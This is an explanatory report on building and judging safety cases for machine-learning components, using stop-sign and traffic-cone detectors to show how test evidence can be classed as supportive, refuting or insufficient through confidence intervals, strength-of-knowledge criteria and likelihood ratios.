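# Evidence-based assurance of machine-learning components: supportive, refuting and insufficient evidence

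## What is a safety case for a learned component?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulations and standards have long required safety cases in industries such as nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control. Developers now also write them for learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. One example is the software that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images. An assessor restates each safety requirement for the component as a claim and judges whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to do either.

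Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) names the Windscale reactor fire in 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which led to the recommendation that operators argue explicitly for the safety of their systems. Having a safety case does not guarantee safety. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in Afghanistan in 2006 even though the type had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the accident, described the document as riddled with errors, found that it missed the key dangers, and concluded that the aircraft would have survived if the safety case had been properly prepared. Critics of the method, most prominently Nancy Leveson, add that people who presume a system is safe tend to collect evidence that agrees with them. Hawkins recommends treating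 the top claim as an open question and looking for challenges to each step of the argument as soon as it is written.

### The basic terms

Assurance means giving grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system holds. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, which also defines a claim as a true-or-false statement. "The detector finds 95% of stop signs within 80 metres" is a claim in this sense, but "the detector is good" hardly qualifies, since nobody could say what would make it false. Evidence is anything that bears on the truth of a claim, such as test results, analyses, design documents or the minutes of a review. The argument is the connected series of claims that leads from the evidence to the conclusion.

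Safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion more probable without proving it. A safety case therefore also needs to state why each piece of evidence bears on its claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work from the 1950s underlies the modern notations, called that reason the warrant. He also included rebuttals, the circumstances in which a claim would fail. Current practice uses a similar concept, the defeater, which is a stated doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

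### One argument in two notations

Engineers usually draw a safety argument as a tree, with the overall claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), the two most popular notations are the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the safety consultancy Adelard developed.

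Hawkins works through an argument for an infusion pump that gives patients insulin. Written out in words, with a piece of evidence supplied for illustration at the bottom, its GSN form runs like this:

- Goal: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
  - Context: "infusion pump" means the device in the design document; "routine use" means use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines; "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
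- Strategy: argue over each credible hazard in the hazard log.
  - Goal: the risk of hypoglycaemia (blood sugar that is too low) is adequately addressed.
    - Solution: the test report on the mechanism that limits the dose.
  - Goal: the risk of hyperglycaemia (blood sugar that is too high) is adequately addressed.
  - Goal: the risk of infection is adequately addressed.

In GSN, a "solution" is a reference to evidence. The last two goals have no solutions yet, and a hollow diamond under each would mark them as undeveloped. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a group within Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), sets the rules. It doesn't allow a goal to support itself, even indirectly. It also states that putting an argument into GSN does not show that it is true, but lets readers see what the author is asserting and challenge it.

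In CAE the goals become claims, the strategy becomes an argument node, and the tree looks much the same. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* treats the argument node as optional where the reasoning is obvious. The notations differ more in how they handle what the author takes for granted. For example, arguing hazard by hazard works only if the log lists every credible hazard. A GSN author can record that as an assumption, which SCSC defines as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. A CAE author who needs to justify it writes a side claim, a claim that a step in the argument is valid, and must then support that claim too. The pump argument would need another side claim lower down, that the dose test reproduces the way patients use the pump. GSN's device for this purpose is the assurance claim point, which refers the reader to a separate argument for confidence in that part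 of the tree.

Side claims are easy to leave out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omits them from its outlines to save space, but cautions that a real application would have to state and justify them. Omitting them is a serious problem for a learned component, because "the test set represents real use" is a side claim, and much of the safety argument depends on it.

### From a requirement to a testable claim

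The best-developed method for building such a case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with the stop-sign detector, and its derivation shows that it takes a lot of reasoning to turn a requirement into something a tester can check.

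The derivation starts from the rule that the vehicle must obey traffic signs. A comparison with a careful and competent human driver could give a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of stop signs the vehicle meets over that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, so the software that decides whether to brake gets several chances. The frame rate and the decision rule determine in how many frames the detector must succeed, and the vehicle's speed and worst-case braking determine the distance from which it must do so. The resulting requirement is that the component must detect any stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit phantom stop signs to fewer than 1% of frames and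 position errors to 1.2 metres.

Many frames give the component many chances to detect a sign only if its failures are reasonably independent from frame to frame, and that assumption is questionable. If a branch hides the sign, the component is likely to miss it in frame after frame, so forty frames give it little more chance of detecting the sign than one.

The requirement is still expressed in terms of metres and signs, whereas the model outputs boxes on an image. Paterson and colleagues therefore translate all three requirements into a single one on mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a model finds, how many of its detections are right and how closely its boxes overlap the true ones. The score for stop signs must be at least 0.90 and must stay there across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscuration and damage to the sign. A tester can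 check this, but the translated requirement may not capture the original intent. For example, a detector that found only 92% of signs, with almost no false alarms, could score above 0.90 and still fail the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask for a demonstration that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, and they make the validity of the translation a separate claim in the argument.

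The same problem appears in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). In its example, the component must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead, in their correct position. The corresponding requirement on the model is that no box it draws may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. But the model can meet this requirement while drawing no box for a pedestrian, so a separate requirement must cover missed pedestrians.

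### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS runs alongside development, and each stage yields both evidence and the piece of argument that uses it.

| Stage | What the developers and assessors do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Fix the system, environment and hazards within which the claims will hold | Safety requirements for the component; descriptions of component, system and environment |
| 2. Requirements | Translate those requirements into measurable ones for the model | The model's safety requirements; results of expert review or simulation |
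| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Justified data requirements; three data sets; a log of how the team produced them; results of the checks |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model, independently of its developers, on data new to it | Test results; formal proofs where feasible; justification of the verification data |
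| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model into the real system and plan its monitoring | Log of deployment assumptions; validation report on the hardware and software; integration test results |

The team may have to return to an earlier stage. If verification exposes a condition in which the model breaks a requirement, for example, they may need to gather more data or revise the requirement. In the last stage of the stop-sign example, the on-board computer needs a lighter software library than the one used in training. The lighter library stores the model's weights at lower precision, which can degrade performance, so the team must rerun the verification on the target hardware.

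Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and left out generative systems such as large language models. Teams have applied it to treatment advice for sepsis, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. These studies show that people can follow the method, but its effectiveness is still under evaluation. The open questions Paterson and colleagues list include how to set precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

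### Why a learned component is harder to assure

Engineers can compare the code of ordinary software with its specification. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding test criterion for safety-critical software. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the logic of the code. Good coverage can justify the claim that the code contains no unintended functions. Engineers cannot check a neural network in a comparable way, because its behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

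Data takes the place of the specification. The developers have pairs of inputs and labels, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and assume that some unknown function f produced the labels. Training searches for a function h that approximates f. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like in sleet, so the examples have to show it, and any gap in the examples is a gap in the specification. Paterson and colleagues imagine a data set for British roads that has too few scenes of heavy rain and includes images from Germany, some of which show signs that do not exist in Britain. In a conventional project, these would be errors in a requirements document, and a reviewer might spot them by reading it. Here someone has to analyse the distribution of the images to find them. The remedy in the example is synthetic rain, which needs a further side claim that it is enough like real rain.

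Test results do not extend reliably to new inputs. A single high-definition frame consists of more than six million numbers, and any test set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible frames. In an illustrative plot for the stop-sign detector, the score drops below the required 0.90 when simulated fog exceeds a certain density, which tests in clear weather would not have shown. Formal verification can sometimes prove that fog below a given density will not change the model's classification, but the proof covers only the images in the verification set, and the techniques do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

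Bloomfield and Rushby raise a more basic difficulty. A safety case sets out the reasons why a system is safe, so those reasons must already be present in the design. Systems built on machine learning may lack the structure that could provide them. If so, the alternative is to place the component in an architecture that needs to put little or no trust in it. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that testers measure things like the percentage of objects a vision system identifies correctly, while everyone wants to know whether the car is safe. However high that percentage is, the safety case must still explain how it relates to the safety of the car.

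### Two kinds of uncertainty

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. The component is built on YOLOv8, an object-detection network, and detects traffic cones for a driving function that recognises highway construction zones. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so its recall, the share of real cones that it finds, was 2,334 out of 2,440, or 95.66%.

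Even if everyone knew that the true recall on highways was exactly 95.66%, whether the detector would find the next cone would still be a matter of chance. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation in the world. In reality the assessor does not know the true recall. The test cones may differ from those on real highways, and some of the labels may be wrong. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more or better evidence could reduce. If all the test cones had stood in daylight, another 10,000 daylight cones would make the estimate for daylight more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about night. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can shift, because misses that look like chance may turn out to follow a pattern once somebody records which cones stood partly behind others.

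The model's uncertainty about one output is different from the assessor's uncertainty about a claim. An object detector gives each box it draws a score, perhaps 0.92 for "cone", that applies only to that box. The assessor is asking about the component as a whole, for example whether its recall on highways is at least 95%. A detector may give high scores to boxes that are wrong, and a cone it misses completely gets no box and so no score. It may also give low scores throughout a foggy scene, while an assessor with plenty of foggy test results knows quite precisely how often it fails there. The scores can be included in a safety case as one more item of evidence, but only after somebody has compared them with the truth.

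Herd, Kelly and colleagues call the assessor's side of this "assurance confidence", meaning trust in the validity of the argument itself. The claim that the cone detector's recall in testing was at least 95% follows arithmetically from its 2,334 hits and 106 misses. But a safety engineer needs a claim about the detector's performance on highways, and those counts are evidence about that only as far as the test cones represent the cones on the road.

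## Why can the answer not always be yes or no?

A claim such as "the detector finds at least 95% of the cones on highways" is either true or false, provided its author has fixed which highways, conditions and distances it covers. The assessor has only evidence about it, and evidence can leave an assessor in three different positions:

- Supportive evidence is strong and relevant enough to accept the claim.
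- Refuting evidence is strong and relevant enough to reject the claim.
- Insufficient evidence is missing, weak, irrelevant or conflicting, so the assessor can neither accept nor reject the claim.

The labels describe the state of the evidence, so a label can change while the detector stays exactly the same.

If an assessor answers "no" whenever the evidence falls short, that answer covers both claims shown to be false and claims that nobody has shown to be true or false. For example, an assessor with no test results for a detector would answer "no" both to "recall is at least 95%" and to "recall is below 95%". One of these claims must be true, so "no" cannot mean "false". Answering "yes" by default has the same fault and is more dangerous.

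Logicians have reached the same conclusion. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) sets out a logic for reasoning from evidence that usually holds but has exceptions, and one of its guiding principles is that such reasoning needs at least three truth values. This logic has four because it separates a lack of evidence from a conflict in the evidence. A statement is "usually true" if there is sufficient evidence for it and insufficient evidence for its negation, "undetermined" if the evidence is insufficient for both, and "ambiguous" if it is sufficient for both. Safety assessors usually put the last two under one label, since neither lets them accept or reject the claim.

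Researchers use different terms for what this report calls "insufficient". Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) treat a claim as true or false only if strong knowledge backs that conclusion, and otherwise as "uncertain". Their method, described in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, was developed largely at the assurance company DNV. Bloomfield and Rushby use "unsupported". Srivastava (2026) uses "unresolved" in *R-BED*, an untested proposal for linking evidence about AI systems to decisions on their deployment.

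### One test result and three requirements

The cone detector found 2,334 of 2,440 test cones, a recall of 95.66%. This result can receive any of the three labels, depending on the recall required. Three requirements, invented for illustration, are at least 94%, at least 95% and at least 97%.

A different sample of 2,440 cones would have given a slightly different figure. The usual normal approximation estimates how much the figure would vary. With p for the measured recall and n for the number of cones, the standard error is

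√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9566 × 0.0434 / 2,440) ≈ 0.0041.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured value, which gives 95.66% ± 0.81 percentage points, or about 94.8% to 96.5%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true recall. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for proportions near 100%, runs from 94.8% to 96.4% and leads to the same labels.

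| Required recall | Misses expected if true recall only just met it | Where the interval lies | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 146 | Entirely above the requirement | Supportive |
| 95% | 122 | On both sides of the requirement | Insufficient |
| 97% | 73 | Entirely below the requirement | Refuting |

The detector missed 106 cones. That is far fewer than 146 and far more than 73, so chance is a poor explanation for either difference. It is also fewer than 122, but a detector with a true recall of exactly 95% would miss 106 or fewer in about 7 tests out of 100. So although the measured recall is above the requirement, the test does not establish that the detector meets it.

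More cones would help. At the same hit rate, the lower end of the interval reaches 95% when 1.96 standard errors equal the gap between 95.66% and 95%:

n = 1.96² × 0.9566 × 0.0434 / 0.00656² ≈ 3,700.

So roughly 1,300 more cones would settle the question. The stricter Wilson method requires about 4,240 in total. Both figures assume that the cones are independent, meaning that whether the detector finds one cone does not affect its chance of finding the next.

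They also assume that the larger test will produce the same hit rate, which nobody can guarantee. If 95.66% is the detector's true recall, a test with 3,700 cones has only about an even chance of showing that the requirement is met, because the measured rate is as likely to come out a little lower as a little higher. To have a 90% chance, the testers should plan for about 10,000 cones. The number needed rises steeply as the true recall approaches the requirement. For a detector with a true recall of 95.1%, the formula that gave 3,700 cones gives about 180,000, and if the true recall is exactly 95%, no amount of testing can be expected to give an answer. Some claims will therefore stay in the third state however diligent the testers are, unless someone improves the detector or changes the requirement.

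### When a test finds no failures

Many safety requirements allow so few failures that a test of ordinary size produces none. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that lower target failure rates require more precise estimates. A test with no failures can look like success even when it was too short to show whether the component meets the requirement.

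Suppose a component may fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. If its true failure rate is r, and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a component failing at exactly 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of such a run:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2,995.

For the looser limits of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, Srivastava lists 299 and 29 clean trials respectively. As a rule of thumb, n clean trials bound the failure rate at about 3/n.

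If a tester runs 300 trials without a failure, the evidence is insufficient to say whether the component meets a limit of 0.1%. It shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%, ten times the limit. A component that fails once in 200 trials, five times too often, would still get through 300 trials without a failure more than one time in five.

The same 300 trials could have refuted the claim. A component that just met the requirement would have less than a 4% chance of failing twice or more in 300 trials, so two failures would be enough to reject the claim at 95% confidence. One failure would not be enough, because it would happen to such a component about a quarter of the time. The planner can therefore know before running any trials that a test of this size can produce refuting or insufficient evidence, but not supportive evidence.

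Realistic limits can be lower still. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system is only a backup for pilots who are watching for the signs themselves, and its failure counts as minor in the aviation scheme. Even so, the component may miss at most 2 in 10,000 signs, a limit that allows for two signs on an average flight. Supporting that limit by trials alone would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. If one approach failed, the testers would need about 24,000 in total.

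### What the interval leaves out

All these calculations measure only the uncertainty due to random sampling, and they rest on assumptions that cannot be checked from the test counts.

To see why independence matters, suppose the 2,440 test cones were 244 cones, each filmed in ten successive frames, and the detector either found a cone in all ten frames or missed it in all ten. The recall would still be 95.66%, but the effective sample size would be 244, and the interval would widen to 93.1–98.2%. All three requirements in the table would then get the label "insufficient", even though the numbers of hits and misses had not changed.

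Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, offer a way to find such assumptions. They adapt four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest level is chance variation, and the second concerns the strength of belief in a probability, which a confidence interval can express. The third concerns the completeness and relevance of the evidence, and the fourth concerns knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work. Numbers become harder to justify at each higher level, and at the top only qualitative judgement remains. An assessor who has dealt only with the two lowest levels may have a precise interval and still be unable to show how the measurement relates to the claim.

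Burton and Herd look for this kind of doubt in a safety argument's context, evidence (which GSN calls a "solution") and inference. Doubt about any of these could undermine the result for the cone detector.

The context determines what the claim is about. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* stresses that reliability depends on the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose one in ten highway cones stands in the dark, the detector finds only 85% of these, and the test set contained none of them. Its recall on highways would be 0.9 × 95.66% + 0.1 × 85%, or 94.6%, which is below the 95% requirement and outside the interval. Testing on more daylight cones would narrow the interval around the wrong figure and make a false claim look supported.

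Sometimes the context is hard to define. In Burton and Herd's example of a component that recognises pedestrians, nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so nobody can be sure that the test data cover all the relevant kinds. One remedy they suggest is to require the component to detect every obstacle instead, human or not, which removes the need to define a pedestrian.

One reason to doubt the evidence is that the labels may be wrong. Human labellers and the detector may overlook the same cones, for instance those lying flat on the road. Such cones would not be counted as hits or misses. If the test images contained just 17 of them, the detector's true recall would be 2,334 out of 2,457, slightly under 95%. Herd and Heinemann allow for such problems by adding uncertainty to the figure they calculate from the counts, partly because they do not know how good the data set is,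 but how much to add is a matter of judgement.

We also can't infer from the score alone whether the system is safe. Like the stop-sign detector, Pai's sign detector has several chances to detect a sign. It processes 12 images during an approach, and further software confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. If the detector misses 96 images, one in each of 96 approaches, the pilots might still get every warning. If it misses all 12 images in each of eight approaches, the pilots get no warning in any of those eight. The score per image is the same in both cases, so Burton recommends that requirements limit the number of successive errors as well as the average rate.

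Fixing one of these parts does not fix the others. Burton and Herd discuss a common safety measure, a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. An assessor has to establish that such inputs will occur in use (context), that tests have shown the monitor detects them (evidence), and that they cause enough of the failures that detecting them matters (inference). Good test results address only the second point, and they are hard to get because the inputs are rare and hard to define. Burton and Herd conclude that a safety argument for a learned component needs qualitative reasoning as well as statistics.

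For a claim like the cone detector's, supportive evidence therefore needs an interval above the requirement, but that interval alone isn't enough. A clear test failure is often more robust evidence, though it can also come from bad labels or from test conditions harsher than those the claim covers.

### Three-way verdicts in other fields

Engineers who test communication equipment have used a third verdict for decades. ITU-T's *Recommendation X.290* (1995), a standard for checking whether equipment follows a communication protocol, provides for pass, fail and inconclusive. A pass means that the outcome "gives evidence of conformance", whereas a fail can mean that it "demonstrates non-conformance". This difference in wording fits the standard's warning that testing can detect errors but not their absence. A tester gives an "inconclusive" verdict when the outcome justifies neither a pass nor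 a fail. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, lists the same three verdicts in its glossary of testing terms.

The standard also separates faults in the test from verdicts on the equipment. If the test case contains an error, the laboratory records a test case error instead of pass, fail or inconclusive. Tests of a learned component need the same distinction. If a script fed the detector corrupted images, the resulting misses are not evidence against the detector.

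Fact-checking research is a closer parallel, because it also compares claims with evidence. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built a data set of 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or "NotEnoughInfo". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. The third label is harder to audit because it has no such sentences to check, so a reader has to repeat the search to confirm that nothing relevant exists. The annotators' agreement on the labels was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so people may still apply the three labels differently.

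*TRUE* (2022), a study of methods for judging whether a text is factually consistent with its source, later merged two of these labels. It counted supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch summaries that go beyond their source, since an invented detail is a fault whether the source contradicts it or never mentions it. But someone who saw only the merged label could not tell which claims were wrong and which merely needed a better source.

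The same confusion has affected medical treatment. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments. They describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. It enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that it needed 1,800, and it had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference its planners thought worthwhile. The investigators took this insufficient evidence as support for the conclusion that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

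Altman and Bland's other main example concerns drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials found a statistically significant effect, but the pooled results of all 24 showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Because most of the individual trials found no significant effect, doctors took a long time to appreciate the value of the main drug, streptokinase. Marking each trial yes or no would have given 19 noes and five yeses, but most of those 19 trials were too small to tell, and their results were still useful when pooled.

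### Does a threshold not settle every case?

An engineer might reply that a threshold always yields a verdict. The requirement is 95%, the detector scored 95.66%, and so it passed.

The detector passed on those 2,440 cones. But in tests of this size, a detector with a true recall of 94.5% would still score 95% or more about one time in seven, and one with a true recall of 95.1% would score below 95% about two times in five.

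A better version of the objection accounts for uncertainty by accepting the component only if the whole interval meets the requirement. This is a sound, cautious way to make a single decision. Srivastava's condition for support works this way for a measured failure rate, requiring that the upper confidence bound not exceed the limit. Two outcomes are enough if the result will only ever be used to grant or withhold approval.

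"Not accepted" causes problems when people use it for more than deciding whether to accept a claim. Both the 95% and the 97% requirement for the cone detector are "not accepted", but they call for different work. The 97% requirement needs a better detector, or a system that can tolerate a weaker one, while the 95% requirement may need only more test cones. The rule can also make a team less cautious. Suppose a reviewer raises the doubt that the detector misses cones lying on their side, and nobody has tested this. This doubt is also a claim, so under the same rule it is "not accepted". If the team takes that to mean the doubt is unfounded, they will ignore a possible hazard.

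The boundaries of the third label depend on conventions. The interval in the table is two-sided, but a requirement for a minimum recall needs only a lower bound. The one-sided lower bound is 94.98% at 95% confidence, just short of the requirement. At 90% confidence it is 95.1%, and the label changes to supportive. An assessor who chose the confidence level after seeing the result could therefore get either label. Srivastava requires assessors to fix the acceptance threshold before the test, and they need to fix the confidence level then too.

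Someone may still have to decide whether to run the component before enough evidence is available. Srivastava therefore records the test result, the status of each claim and the deployment decision separately. A manager may allow limited use while a claim is unsettled, but this exception needs a reason, an approver and an expiry date, and it does not change the claim's status.

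## How is evidence judged supportive, refuting or insufficient?

The test counts alone put the cone detector's recall above 94%. Before accepting the claim that it finds at least 94% of the cones on highways, an assessor also has to judge whether the test cones resemble highway cones, whether the labels are right and whether to trust the testers. These judgements begin with leaf claims, the claims in an argument that rest directly on evidence and not on other claims. Hafver and colleagues presented a procedure for judging leaf claims at a conference in Stavanger in June 2025. It relies on strength of knowledge, a qualitative judgement of how good the basis for a conclusion is.

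### Four criteria for strong knowledge

Risk analysts had a list of conditions for strong knowledge: very reasonable assumptions, broad agreement among experts, enough reliable data, and a good understanding of the phenomena involved. Hafver and colleagues adapted this list to the claims in an assurance argument. The table lists their four criteria and applies them to the cone detector in an invented example.

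| Criterion | What must hold | For the cone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The evidence points consistently towards "true" or towards "false". There is enough of it, and it is representative enough, to make the conclusion reliable. Somebody has looked for counter-evidence and included it. | The test set covers night, rain and fallen cones, and the testers searched for scenes in which the detector fails. |
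| Interpretation | The reading of the evidence is uncontroversial and unambiguous. Somebody has tried to expose biases and hidden assumptions. | Everyone agrees on what counts as a found cone, and somebody has checked that the testers did not count one cone ten times. |
| Source | The source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or a trusted party without such a conflict has verified the evidence. | An outside laboratory has repeated the test. |
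| Method | The method is a recognised one and the testers applied it correctly, or qualified independent experts have examined a new method and found it appropriate. | The testers followed an established protocol for object detection. |

Knowledge is strong only if all four criteria hold. If they do, the assessor judges the claim true (supportive evidence) or false (refuting evidence). If any criterion fails, the evidence is insufficient. The confidence interval from the cone test addresses only part of the direction criterion, because it shows that there were enough cones but not that they were representative.

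The rule is strict for learned components because developers usually test their own models first, and a developer whose contract depends on the result has a conflict of interest. A test with 10,000 cones run by such a developer would fail the source criterion until someone independent verified it. This is one reason AMLAS requires verification that is independent of the developers.

Refuting evidence has to meet the same standard as supportive evidence. The cone detector missed far too many cones for a 97% requirement, but if nobody trusts the labels, this evidence is insufficient to refute the claim. The assessor cannot accept the claim whether the evidence is refuting or insufficient. The distinction still matters if the team repairs only proven faults, because a credible warning from a doubtful test would then lead to more paperwork and leave the detector unchanged.

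### When a claim may be assumed

Some claims have weak evidence or none, and an argument may still need them. Hafver and colleagues allow an assessor to assume such a claim if there are reliable means either to enforce it or to detect that it has become false and respond. If the claim concerns something outside the team's control, the assessor may assume it when it is reasonable to demand that somebody else controls it. The complete procedure for a leaf claim is:

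1. If there is direct evidence and all four criteria hold, call the claim true or false.
2. Otherwise, check whether somebody can control the claim. If so, treat it as an assumption.
3. If nobody can, try to break the claim into narrower ones that evidence or controlled assumptions could settle.
4. If that fails too, label the evidence insufficient.

"The detector operates only in daylight" is a good candidate for an assumption, since software can switch the driving function off at sunset. "The detector finds at least 95% of highway cones" is a poor candidate, because nobody can enforce it and the detector gives no signal when it misses a cone. The vehicle would need something else, such as a second sensor, to detect missed cones soon enough to respond. The team would then need evidence that this sensor works, so the assumption would add a new leaf claim.

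Passing responsibility to others is also risky. A team might make its safety case depend on the assumption that road crews always stand cones upright. This requirement may be reasonable, but it only protects people if the crews know about it and comply.

An assumed claim still lacks supportive evidence. Hafver and colleagues mark assumed claims with an exclamation mark in their diagrams, so readers can distinguish them from claims that evidence has established.

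### Would the evidence be surprising if the claim were false?

The direction criterion requires consistent evidence, but evidence can be consistent and still weak. If almost every detector passes a certain test, a long list of passes says little about any one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with this problem in their method, Assurance 2.0, which they introduced in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They use confirmation measures, which are formulas for how strongly evidence bears on a claim. One of these came out of codebreaking by I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War:

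Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E | ¬C) is its probability if C is false. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. The evidence favours the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1. The logarithm is positive, negative or zero in these three cases, respectively.

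Suppose half of the detectors submitted to an assessor are adequate, and the assessor can choose an easy test or a demanding one. The pass rates are invented.

| | Easy test | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate detectors that pass | 99% | 80% |
| Inadequate detectors that pass | 90% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.1 | 16 |
| Probability that the detector is adequate after a pass | 52% | 94% |
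| Probability that it is adequate after a failure | 9% | 17% |

Passing the easy test raises the probability only from 50% to 52%, because most inadequate detectors would also pass. Failing it lowers the probability to 9%, which is stronger evidence against the detector than failing the demanding test. A test can therefore be very good for refuting a claim even when passing it gives almost no support. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), an early proposal to use confirmation theory for autonomous vehicles, recommended this kind of measure because it treats claim and counterclaim symmetrically, so the assessor has to consider both.

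The ratio also shows why a high final probability does not prove that the evidence was good. If the assessor had been 95% sure of the detector before the easy test, a pass would raise that only to 95.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to look at how far the evidence moved the probability as well as at its final value.

Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a medical test that detects every case of a disease and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, but if only 1% of the population has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. Accepting a claim therefore requires both evidence that discriminates well and a high probability of the claim given that evidence. In a later version of their method, described in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance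 2.0 Arguments* (2025), the assessor first uses a measure such as Good's to decide whether the evidence discriminates well enough, and only then estimates the probability of the claim.

The same calculation can account for doubts about source and method, and a small doubt can more than halve the likelihood ratio. If there is a 10% chance that the script for the demanding test reports a pass whatever the detector does, inadequate detectors would appear to pass 14.5% of the time instead of 5%. The likelihood ratio of a pass would then drop from 16 to below 6.

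P(E | ¬C) is usually the hardest number to estimate, because a claim can be false in many ways. Suppose the claim is that the cone detector's recall is at least 95%, and the detector misses exactly 106 of 2,440 independent cones. This result is more than 10²⁰ times as likely with 96% recall as with 90%, but only about three times as likely as with 94.9%. It therefore practically rules out a recall far below 95% but is only weak evidence against one just below it. To get a single likelihood ratio, the assessor has to decide how probable each recall below 95% was before the test, which the test result cannot show.

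### More of the same, or something different?

After a successful test, another success on similar data is hardly surprising and so adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby express this in an equation, where E₁ is the evidence already accepted and E₂ is the new evidence:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which E₂ raises the probability of the claim. It is large when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if the claim is also true.

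After a first daylight test, an assessor might be 60% confident that the cone detector is adequate on highways. An adequate detector would pass a second daylight test 99% of the time, and an inadequate one that had passed the first would pass 98% of the time, so a pass would raise confidence only to 60.2%. An adequate detector might pass a night test 90% of the time and an inadequate one 30% of the time, so a pass would raise confidence from 60% to 82%.

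*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to a claim that a developer would detect new kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack within a day. The developer might monitor criminal forums and receive reports from companies' security teams. How much the reports add depends on how often they reveal attacks that the forum monitoring misses. Barrett and colleagues conclude that experts would have to judge this, and that thinking about it could also help the developer decide which monitoring to build.

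### The claim that the evidence is about

Evidence can strongly support one claim but give little support to a similar-sounding one. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured", such as the result of a test, from a claim about "something useful", such as the safety of a component. They advise assessors to weigh evidence in relation to the useful claim.

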